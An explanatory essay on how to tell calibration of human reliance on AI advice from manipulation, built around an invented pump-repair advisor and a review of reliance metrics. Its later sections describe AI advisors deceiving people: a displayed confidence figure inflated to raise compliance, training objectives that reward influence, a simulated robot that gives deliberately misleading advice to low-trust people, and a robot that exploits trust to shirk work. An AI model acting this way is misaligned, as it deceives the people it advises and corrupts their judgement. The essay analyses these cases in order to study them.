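# Distinguishing Calibration from Manipulation of Human Reliance on AI

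## What reliance, calibration and manipulation mean

An AI advisor is a system that recommends an answer or an action while a person makes the final decision. Radiologists work with such systems, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is normal before deciding whether to sign. People respond to the recommendation itself, but also to the confidence figure next to it, the explanation under it, the citations and the tone, so the designers of these features influence how much people rely on the advice. Researchers call this influence calibration when it fits people's reliance to the quality of the advice, and most of us would call it manipulation when it works by getting around their judgement. In some cases it is hard to tell which has happened, as in the following invented example.

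A depot repairs industrial pumps. For each pump, a technician has to decide whether the fault is electrical or mechanical, and opening the wrong side wastes half a day in either case. Technicians working alone get 70% of the pumps right. The depot buys an advisor that gets 80% right and shows a confidence figure beside each recommendation. Before launch, the developers test two versions on a thousand pumps each. The first shows 80%, which is accurate. Technicians follow it in half of the cases where they disagree with it, and they get 750 pumps right. The second makes the same recommendations but shows 90%. Technicians follow it in 80% of disagreements and get 780 pumps right. Without telling the depot, the developers ship the second version because people follow it more and make fewer mistakes.

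There is a decent case that the developers helped the technicians, and a decent case that they manipulated them. The technicians want to find the fault, and they now find it more often. Since the advisor is better at this than they are, a well-informed technician would also follow it more. But the number is false. The technicians weigh their own judgement against it, believing it is the advisor's success rate, when the developers chose it for its effect on them. The depot is fictional, but a real experiment found a similar effect. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) raised the confidence that an advisor displayed, found that people's final answers improved, and conceded that "the AI can mislead the user".

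### The advisor setting

Psychologists study advice-taking with the judge-advisor system, in which a person (the judge) answers a question alone, sees an advisor's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Researchers studying AI advice have mostly kept this order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice. Of these, 20 had people decide in steps. Four presented the advice together with the question.

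The order matters because it lets an observer see when the technician and the advisor disagree, which is when the advisor's influence is visible. If a technician thinks "electrical" and the advisor then shows "electrical", an observer can learn little about that influence from the final answer, since the technician would probably have given it anyway. A person's reliance level is how often they switch to the advisor's answer when the two disagree, so at the depot it was 50% with the true figure and 80% with the inflated one. A cue is anything that comes with the advice and can change this level, such as the confidence figure. Outside the laboratory, people often read the advice before forming their own view, and then nobody can say for certain what they would have done without it.

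### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on the advisor's recommendation, which is a behaviour an observer can count. Trust is an attitude. People use the two words almost interchangeably in conversation, and researchers have done the same in a good deal of their work.

The standard separation of trust from reliance comes from research on automation that predates chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller but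 have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. If a depot manager orders the staff to follow the advisor, for example, reliance will be 100% even if the staff resent it.

Definitions of trust vary. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which would be an intention in Lee and See's chain. Under either definition, reliance is what the person does.

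The distinction between trust and reliance matters in practice because researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires and reliance by watching decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave users information about an expert system. The information brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Raees and Papangelis conclude from more recent experiments that trust scores do not show whether people rely on an AI system appropriately. So a vendor who reports that users trust the pump advisor more since the update has not shown how they use it or whether they use it well.

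### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Lee and See worked with an older pair of terms, misuse and disuse, and gave examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Over-reliance is the more common worry about chatbots, with some reason: people who got no feedback on their answers came round to an always-wrong chatbot's position 48% of the time in an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

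Both errors occur at the depot. Assume the technicians' mistakes are independent of the advisor's. Out of a thousand pumps, the technician and the advisor are both right on 560 (0.7 × 0.8 × 1,000) and both wrong on 60. They disagree on the other 380. Since there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time, the advisor on 240 pumps and the technician on 140. Assume also that the technicians cannot tell the advisor's correct recommendations from its wrong ones, so they follow both equally often.

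| Figure on display | Reliance level | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Both wrong from the start | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 70 | 120 | 60 | 250 |
| 90% | 80% | 112 | 48 | 60 | 220 |

The inflated figure prevented 72 mistakes that the technicians would have made by overriding good advice, but it also led them to give up the right answer on 42 more pumps. The net result was 30 fewer mistakes, though someone whose pump was among the 42 might not consider that an improvement.

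The counts in the table depend on hindsight. Raees and Papangelis report that researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. But nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong, so a technician who sensibly follows a better-informed advisor will sometimes be counted as over-reliant. For judging influence, it makes more sense to define appropriate reliance as the pattern of following and overriding that gives the best expected result with the information available to the person.

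### Two meanings of calibration

Mehrotra and colleagues trace research on calibrating people's trust in machines back to a model that Muir published in 1987. In the best-known version, Lee and See plotted the automation's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust is well calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Lee and See also considered the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is low when a person trusts a system as a whole, regardless of which function is running or what the conditions are. A technician who trusts the advisor equally on small pumps, where it is excellent, and on large ones, where it is poor, might have well-calibrated trust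 on average but trust it too little on the small pumps and too much on the large ones.

A person can also end up on the diagonal by luck, or because somebody steered them there. Lee and See treated this separately as the basis of trust, meaning information about what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. The technicians at the depot have one piece of information about what the advisor does, and it is false. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as warranted when the system is trustworthy, and distrust as warranted when it is not. A stricter definition is more useful here, in which trust is warranted when the advisor's trustworthiness causes it, so that trust would fall if the advisor got worse.

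Calibration of reliance applies the same idea to behaviour rather than attitudes, and to an influence rather than a state. It is influence that moves a person's reliance toward appropriate reliance by way of the advisor's actual quality. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting "by way of". The 90% figure moved the technicians in the right direction, since the advisor is right in 240 of the 380 disagreements and conceding another one is therefore more likely to be right than wrong. Whether the figure moved them by way of the advisor's quality is debatable. The technicians responded to a made-up number, but the developers made it up only because they knew that the advisor was the better judge.

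Confidence calibration is different from calibration of reliance, and the shared word causes a lot of confusion. It is a property of the advisor's stated confidence and does not involve the user. If an advisor is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0 is perfect. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured 0.074 for their advice before they altered it. At the depot there is only one group, so the error is 0 for the version that shows 80% and 0.10 for the version that shows 90%.

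So the technicians relied too little on the version with perfect confidence calibration, and came closer to the right level of reliance with the poorly calibrated one. Calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance, or the reverse. An advisor that always shows 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help users identify the 20% of its answers that are wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) argues that well-calibrated AI confidence is also harder to achieve, and rarer, than researchers tend to assume.

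### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), defines several kinds of influence. Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence and leaves the person free to think them over. Manipulation is persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is separate from all of these because it forcibly narrows the person's options.

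The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is essentially trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason. A useful working definition is influence that takes effect by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. This definition does not require the influence to be deliberate. A company may train an AI advisor on how often users accept its recommendations and end up with an overconfident tone that no employee chose, and it would be odd if the lack of intent alone ruled out manipulation.

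Persuasion and reliance overlap but differ. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) treats persuasion as a shift in attitude and reliance as following advice in a decision, which a person can do even with no prior opinion.

Under these definitions, the depot case does not involve coercion, because the technicians can override the advisor whenever they like. It does seem to involve deception, since the developers displayed a figure they knew to be false and the technicians believed it. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest a possible defence when they describe altered confidence as a nudge, a small change in presentation that steers people without forcing them. They argue that people are bad at reading probabilities and may not take in what a confidence of 0.7 implies. If the technicians treat "80%" as though it meant something like 70%, then "90%" may give them a more accurate idea of the advisor than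 the true number would. To rely on this defence, the developers would have to establish that the technicians misread probabilities in this way. Better results on a thousand pumps do not establish it, because a false belief can also lead people to make better decisions.

Good results do not clear the developers of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. On that view, the developers may have wronged the technicians and improved their work with the same number. Lawmakers have sometimes cared mainly about outcomes. For example, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

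### Three candidate tests

One can use any of three tests to decide whether an influence like this calibrates reliance or manipulates it. The first is whether the influence tracks accuracy, meaning that reliance would have risen less if the advisor had been worse. The second is whether it exploits a bias, a predictable error in reasoning such as mistaking confidence for competence. The third is whether the person can check the advisor's accuracy, for example by comparing the 90% with its record on the last few hundred pumps.

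None of these is obviously enough alone. Selective disclosure can change a decision while every disclosed fact remains true, as Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. The developers might argue that their false figure tracks accuracy, since they would have picked a lower one for a worse advisor. Almost any presentation relies on some bias. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, or mention one before the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The ability to check hardly helps a technician with forty pumps waiting, who will not open the advisor's log however easy it is to find. And people seek advice largely on matters they cannot check.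 A patient cannot verify an honest specialist's reading of a scan, but nobody calls the specialist a manipulator for that.

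## Working out how much reliance is appropriate

To judge whether an influence calibrates reliance, one has to know how much reliance is appropriate. Hindsight is a poor guide because people cannot know, when they decide, which recommendations are wrong. Yet 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed score people by whether they followed the advisor when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Such a score can rate less appropriate reliance as better.

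At the depot, with 90% on display, the technicians got 780 pumps right. They would have got 800 right by following the advisor every time, so they relied on it too little. But they accepted wrong advice on 112 pumps and rejected right advice on only 48, so a researcher scoring them in hindsight would conclude that they relied on it too much, and might recommend a warning. The standard scoring also adds to the 112 the 60 pumps that both the technicians and the advisor got wrong from the start, although the advisor changed nothing there.

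Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little, but most of the lost performance came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition calls over-reliance. Hindsight scoring also gives all errors the same weight, whether the person overrode an advisor that was about as likely to be right as they were or one that was far more likely to be right.

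A better standard judges a decision to rely on AI by what the person could have known at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this strategy-graded reliance, as opposed to outcome-graded reliance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) likewise argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must allow for the limited information people have when they decide.

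How much this changes depends on the advisor's errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish random errors, which follow no pattern, from systematic ones, which a person may learn to recognise. If all the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow either the person or the advisor, whichever is right more often. The depot's technicians cannot tell the advisor's right recommendations from its wrong ones, so the appropriate reliance level for them is 100%, and both figures left them short of it. This is an argument for taking the technicians out of the decision, unless they know something about individual pumps that the advisor does not, or the depot wants a person to answer for each repair.

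### The rational benchmark

Guo and colleagues compare a person with an imaginary decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Suppose the depot buys a better advisor, which marks each recommendation as high or low confidence instead of showing a single figure. On 100 pumps, it disagrees with one technician about a yes/no question, whether the fault is electrical, and it is right on 70 of them. It marks 60 of these recommendations as high confidence and is right on 54. It marks the other 40 as low confidence and is right on 16.

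An advisor can reasonably recommend an answer with a 40% chance of being right, because the 40% applies only to pumps on which the technician disagrees. An experienced person's disagreement is evidence against the advisor, so the advisor would normally be right more often over all its low-confidence recommendations.

Someone who had to rely on either the advisor or their own judgement for every pump would choose the advisor and get 70 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational baseline. Someone who could decide pump by pump would follow the high-confidence recommendations and override the low-confidence ones, and get 54 + 24 = 78 right. This score is the rational benchmark, and it sets the appropriate reliance level at 60%.

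The technician follows 50 of the 70 right recommendations and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. That is a reliance level of 60%, which is the rational level. Yet the technician gets only 70 pumps right (50 by following and 20 by overriding), no more than someone who always follows the recommendations. The technician relies on the AI for the right number of pumps but for some of the wrong ones, for example by overriding 8 of the high-confidence recommendations and following 8 of the low-confidence ones.

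Guo and colleagues separate the two problems with another imaginary decision-maker, who must follow the advisor exactly as often as the real person does but can choose in which cases. This decision-maker ranks the disagreements by how much more likely the advisor is to be right than the person, then follows the advisor in the top-ranked cases, up to the required number. The decision-maker's score is the mis-reliant benchmark. In the table, S is the payoff from an answer, E is an average over cases, and the scores are correct answers per 100 disagreements.

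| Quantity | Definition | Technician |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level, γ | Probability of choosing the advisor's answer, given a disagreement | 60% |
| Rational baseline, R₀ | The larger of E[S(own answer)] and E[S(advisor's answer)] | 70 |
| Rational benchmark, R | Largest E[S] for someone who chooses case by case, using the information on each | 78 |
| Value of rational complementation, Δ | R − R₀ | 8 |
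| Mis-reliant benchmark, Rₘ | Largest E[S] at reliance level γ | 78 |
| Actual performance, B | E[S(final answer)] | 70 |
| Reliance loss | (R − Rₘ) / Δ | 0 |
| Discrimination loss | (Rₘ − B) / Δ | 100% |

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the advisor too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it on the wrong cases. Dividing by Δ expresses both as a share of what a perfect combination of person and advisor could add. The technician loses all of that potential gain, entirely through discrimination loss. Urging them to follow the advisor more would not help by itself, because the 40 recommendations they override are right half the time, and following more of them at random would gain nothing on average.

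Other people could fall short of 78 for different reasons:

| Person | Reliance level | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician | 60% | 70 | 0 | 100% |
| Always follows | 100% | 70 | 100% | 0 |
| Follows all high-confidence and a random half of low-confidence advice | 80% | 74 | 50% | 0 |
| Follows 60% of recommendations at random | 60% | 54 | 0 | 300% |

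The score in the last row comes from a formula in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). If a person follows a share A of recommendations without being able to tell which are right, and the advisor is right with probability p, the person's expected accuracy is A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p). Here that is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. The paper also gives the range of accuracy possible at a given level of reliance. With an advisor that is right 70% of the time, someone who follows it 60% of the time can be right anywhere from 30% to 90% of the time. So a vendor who reports only how often people accept its recommendations has revealed little about how well those people decide.

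The advisor's accuracy alone also doesn't determine Δ. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of an AI's signal on its own from its joint value with what the person already knows, and argues that the joint value is usually the one that matters for assistance. If the advisor were right on 70% of both the high-confidence and the low-confidence pumps, it would still be right on 70 overall, but the label wouldn't help the person decide when to override it. The benchmark would fall to 70 and Δ to zero.

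The payoff can count some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose that rejecting right advice does the depot three times as much harm as accepting wrong advice. On the 40 low-confidence pumps, overriding would then do 16 × 3 = 48 units of harm and following would do 24. The appropriate reliance level rises from 60% to 100%, although neither the advisor nor the technician has changed. Anyone who claims that an influence moved people toward appropriate reliance is therefore also judging how much each kind of mistake matters, and the people receiving the advice may disagree with that judgment.

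The benchmark could also seem unfair, because the imaginary decision-maker knows that low-confidence advice is right 40% of the time when the two disagree, but a real technician knows this only if somebody has told them or they have kept count. This is a good reason not to blame the technician for discrimination loss. It measures what the person and the display achieve together, and a depot that never explains its labels can cause a lot of it.

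### The losses in real experiments

Guo and colleagues recalculated the benchmarks for three published experiments. In one from 2019, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with various kinds of AI help. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from using both the participants' judgments and the AI's, so the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people with AI could outperform the AI alone. It was still useful for comparing displays. A heatmap explanation and a statement of the model's accuracy produced similar reliance loss, but the accuracy statement produced less discrimination loss.

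Bansal and colleagues avoided that problem in 2021 by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants, who answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. People with AI advice scored higher than both the AI and people working alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis supports this only in part. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this barely lowered their performance. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so persuading them to trust it less would not have fixed the main problem.

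In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that predicting first brought people closer to the right amount of reliance (lower reliance loss) but made them slightly worse at picking the cases in which to rely on the AI (higher discrimination loss).

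The sizes of these losses are uncertain. Hardly any two hotel reviews are alike, so there is no track record of how often an AI is right on similar ones. The main estimate in the reanalysis treats each case as its own category, so its ideal decision-maker in effect knows every outcome, which reintroduces hindsight. On the 100 pumps, the same procedure would raise the benchmark from 78 to 100. The technician, who relies on the advisor exactly as much as they should, would then appear to have a reliance loss of 33% and a discrimination loss of 67%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is an upper bound. They also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions still hold. The finding that discrimination was the bigger problem in the law school questions is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for it.

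The framework also assumes that the person ends up with either their own answer or the advisor's. This suits a yes/no question but not an estimate of repair costs, where a technician whose own figure is £400 may well settle on £500 after seeing the advisor's figure of £600.

Advice in prose raises a further difficulty because the same information can be worded in many ways. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, define the value lost through wording as the payoff an ideal reader would get from a message minus the payoff that actual readers get. Nobody can observe an ideal reader, so they prompted language models to act as one. They also ran a study in which 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered US medical licensing exam questions, read a language model's analysis and could then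 change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in an average of 2.81% of cases people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which Cheng and colleagues present as a safety concern.

That count also relies on hindsight. The models' answers were right in 65% of trials, so a participant who could infer the model's answer from each analysis and always adopted it would have beaten the real participants by more than seven percentage points. Participants who were wrong at first corrected their answer only 36.4% of the time when the model was right. On these figures, participants lost more accuracy by keeping wrong answers than by giving up right ones.

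### Two simpler rates

A benchmark needs enough past cases to show how often the advisor is right in each kind of situation. Schemmer and colleagues propose two rates that require only the person's first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer, though outside experiments even the first answer is often missing. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the advisor agreed from the start.

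Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advisor was right. For the technician it is 50/70, or 71%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer when they were right at first and the advisor was wrong. For the technician it is 20/30, or 67%. On yes/no questions, adding the two and subtracting 100% gives discrimination, which is how much more often the person follows right advice than wrong advice. The technician follows 71% of right recommendations and 33% of wrong ones, a gap of 38 points. At the depot with the single figure, relative AI reliance rose from 50% to 80% and relative self-reliance fell from 50% to 20% when the developers inflated the figure, so discrimination stayed at zero.

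These rates are enough to compare two cues if similar people judge the same cases and one rate rises while the other holds steady. If one rises and the other falls, the net result depends on the mix of cases. A cue that raised the technician's relative AI reliance by 10 points and cut relative self-reliance by 20 would gain 7 pumps and lose 6. If the advisor were right in only 50 of the 100 disagreements, the same cue would gain 5 and lose 10. The rates also don't show how much better the technician could do. Schemmer and colleagues concede that a perfect score on both is only a theoretical goal, and even the ideal decision-maker at the depot would score 77% and 80%.

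Either rate can mislead on its own. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was right half the time by design. Without explanations, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But relative AI reliance was only 30%, so people were mostly ignoring the advice, and kept their own answer in 70% of the cases where it would have corrected them. When the advisor highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 39%, relative self-reliance fell to 69%, and discrimination rose from about 1 point to 8. This improvement is modest, and the change in relative AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

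A rise in overall appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations made people follow the advice more, with no detectable difference in this effect between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. When an advisor is right in most disagreements, following it more will improve results, but it does not help people recognise errors.

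Less reliance is not automatically safer either. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people classify images with mock AI advice that got worse partway through. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions.

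### Advice with no right answer

All of this assumes that the correct answer eventually becomes known, as when somebody opens the pump and finds the fault. If a person asks a chatbot whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children, there is no agreed payoff to average, so there is no benchmark and no loss to measure. The person's own view seems the natural substitute for accuracy, but a view includes both a decision and the reasons behind it, and the decision can fail to match the reasons.

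*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a November 2026 study of how people choose among AI advisors, tested whether people care about an advisor's recommendation or the values behind it. The researchers measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. They treated the option that fitted a participant's stronger value as the one the participant favoured. Three chatbots then gave advice. One recommended the favoured option for reasons drawn from the stronger value, and another recommended the same option for reasons drawn from the competing value. The third used the stronger value to argue for the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone who values caring for others above achievement to miss a friend's party and prepare for work, because looking after a friendship also means not overextending yourself.

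Participants chose this last chatbot as the one they would ask in 40% of cases, compared with 31% for the chatbot that matched them on both counts and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Scoring advisors by agreement with people's decisions would have ranked this chatbot last. When participants chose among the same chatbots for new tasks, none had a clear lead. Participants were also warier of giving a chatbot a larger role. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about whom to let act for them.

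The study is weak evidence about appropriate reliance because the choices were hypothetical and nobody measured what participants decided after reading the advice. The researchers also used the questionnaire to infer which option participants favoured, instead of asking them. Some participants may have favoured the opposite option, in which case the chatbot that seemed to challenge them was agreeing with them.

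Still, the materials show that values alone cannot replace accuracy, because the researchers could argue sensibly for either option from the same value. Agreement with the person's first inclination is no better as a standard, because a chatbot that only flattered people would score perfectly. A more promising standard is the decision a person would reach after hearing a good case for each side. Suppose that 60% of people in some situation would take the promotion after reading both cases, but 85% do so after talking to a chatbot that argues only for taking it. The 25-point gap measures how far the chatbot steered them, and we can calculate it without deciding whether promotions are good. However, the method requires two equally well-written cases, and people's answers may depend on which they read first.

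Accuracy also matters in personal advice, since much of it rests on facts. Questions such as whether the new job involves travel, or whether the employer would let the person step back after a year, have right answers, so the usual benchmark applies when people rely on the chatbot for them. Asking people later whether they are happy with the decision is a weaker check, because the advice may have shaped their satisfaction as well as the decision.

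## What the advisor gains by changing a person's reliance

Developers have to reward an advisor in training even when its advice has no right answer. The reward often depends on what people do with the advice, in which case the advisor can score higher by changing how much they rely on it. The advisor gains only the extra score, and it doesn't have to want anything, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

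### Why a team objective rewards influence

Suppose the depot's developers stop choosing the confidence figure and instead let the advisor choose what to display, rewarding it whenever the technician's final diagnosis is right. This is a team objective because it scores the joint result of the technician and the advisor instead of the advisor's own accuracy.

Let a be the probability that the advisor is right, h the probability that the person is right alone, and p the probability that the person follows the advice, whatever its quality. Then

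team accuracy = pa + (1 − p)h = h + p(a − h)

Team accuracy rises by a − h per unit of p. At the depot, a − h is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, so moving the reliance level from 50% to 80% produced 30 more correct diagnoses per thousand pumps. At another depot, where less experienced technicians get only 65% right alone, the gain per unit is 0.15. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 there lifts the team from 72.5% to 78.5% with no improvement in the advice. To get the same result with p still at 0.5, the advisor would have to be right 92% of the time, which means removing 60% of its errors. A more persuasive tone is probably much easier to find, and the objective rewards both changes equally.

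If the advisor is worse than the person, a − h is negative, and the team objective rewards the advisor for getting people to ignore it. An advisor that is rewarded whenever people accept its recommendations would still gain from more reliance in this case, because its whole reward is p.

The main weakness of this toy model is its assumption that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. A person who can partly tell them apart may do worse when the advisor has more influence. For example, the advisor that labels its recommendations as high or low confidence would lower the team's score if it talked a technician out of overriding the low-confidence ones. The model also treats h as fixed, although technicians who stop diagnosing pumps for themselves may get worse at it. Each unit of p would then be worth more, so the advisor would gain from a decline that its own influence had caused.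 Finally, the model treats all mistakes as equally bad, which may not be true for the depot.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) proposed training AI to maximize the team's result, using a model in which people respond to the AI's stated confidence. A person either accepts the recommendation or solves the task alone. A right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −β, and solving the task subtracts λ for effort. A rational person who believes the stated confidence accepts the advice when that confidence is at least h − λ/(1 + β), where h is the person's chance of being right alone. With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold for a person who is always right is 75%. Classifiers trained this way usually gave up some accuracy on uncertain cases, which the person would solve anyway, and made more predictions above the threshold.

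The objective assumes that stated confidence is accurate but does little to keep it accurate. Suppose the classifier has an 80% chance of being right. With the same costs, its average score is 0.36 if it states 80%, 0.50 if it states less than 75% and leaves the case to the person, and 0.60 if it states 100%. The accurate figure scores worst, although a person who accepts the advice does equally well whether the display shows 80% or 100%. Bansal and colleagues found that the training score and the real payoff often diverged. For a classifier predicting deaths in hospital, the score rose from 0.694 to 0.760 while the payoff from the final decisions fell from 0.800 to 0.765. They attribute this to a general mismatch between training objectives and outcome measures. On a credit-risk dataset, the classifier learned to report low confidence on every case, which left all the decisions to the person.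 The study involved no human participants, and Bansal and colleagues warn in their ethical statement that accepting every confident recommendation can be dangerous in practice.

### A robot that expects people to reverse its advice

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, calculated the best strategy for a robot that takes a person's trust into account. In their simulation, the robot enters each of 15 sites first, scans for threats and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. If there is a threat, the combined loss in health and time is 110 without the gear and 61 with it. If there is no threat, the loss is 6 without the gear and 50 with it.

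In this model, a person's trust is their count of successes divided by the total of successes and failures, and it equals the probability that they follow the next recommendation. If a recommendation matches what is at the site, the success count goes up by 10. Otherwise the failure count goes up by 20, because failures affect trust more. Someone who starts with a success count of 100 and a failure count of 50 has a trust of 67%, which one correct recommendation raises to 69% and one incorrect recommendation lowers to 59%.

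The paper compares two assumptions about what people do when they don't follow the robot. In the disuse model, they ignore it and go by an earlier, less accurate report on the site. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what it recommends.

The robot gave honest advice under the disuse model but misled people with low trust under the reverse psychology model. For example, if a person follows advice 30% of the time and reverses it 70% of the time, and the robot's readings are right 80% of the time, the person decides correctly in 38% of cases when the robot recommends what it believes (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) and in 62% when it recommends the opposite. The person also finds at the site that the bad advice was wrong, so their trust falls further and they reverse the advice more reliably. The best strategy was to mislead even people whose trust was slightly above one half,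 because failures lower trust faster than successes raise it. In this model, the robot gains when it can predict the person, and someone who deeply distrusts it is as predictable as someone who deeply trusts it.

The experiment had no human participants, and the evidence the paper cites for reverse psychology comes from how people treat each other. Still, the robot's deceptive strategy followed from the mission score and an assumption about how people respond, without anyone programming it to deceive.

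Guo, Shi and Yang corrected this with a bonus for gaining trust, which is about 30 at the first site and shrinks to less than 0.05 at the last. The robot now gave honest advice in most situations when several sites were still ahead. At the last site it went back to misleading people with low trust, because the bonus there was so small. When people's trust began at two thirds, the bonus hardly changed the average cost of a mission (801 instead of 798). When it began at one third, the average cost rose from 768 to 833, and trust ended at 0.35 instead of 0.22.

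The bonus works because only being right can raise trust in this model. The simulation gives the bonus whenever the recommendation matches what is at the site, so a bonus for trust rewards accuracy. Real people also come to trust an advisor because it sounds confident or gives fluent explanations. If the depot rewarded its advisor for gaining the technicians' trust, the advisor could earn the bonus by displaying 90% instead of 80%, without making any better diagnoses. The problem would be worse for a chatbot whose users seldom learn whether its advice was right, because the bonus would then reward almost nothing but seeming trustworthy.

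In a follow-up by Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot's bonus at each step is the change in a function of the person's trust. Over the mission, these changes add up to the difference between the function's starting and ending values, so a designer can cap in advance how much task performance the robot will sacrifice for the bonus. The cap does not limit how the robot gains trust, but that isn't an issue in this paper because trust still depends only on the robot's performance.

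### Gaining from a false impression

A robot can also gain by getting people to rely on it less. In Losey and Sadigh's *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), a person and a robot both want plates on a table, and each would rather the other carried them. The person does not know how hard carrying is for the robot. In each of two rounds, each can bring up to two plates. If the robot acts as though the person knew how hard carrying was for it, it carries all four plates and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4. If it counts on the person's trust, it brings one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches two more. The robot now scores 2.8 and the person 2. The robot would carry all four plates if the person realised that it might be trying to mislead them and started out fairly sure that carrying was easy for it.

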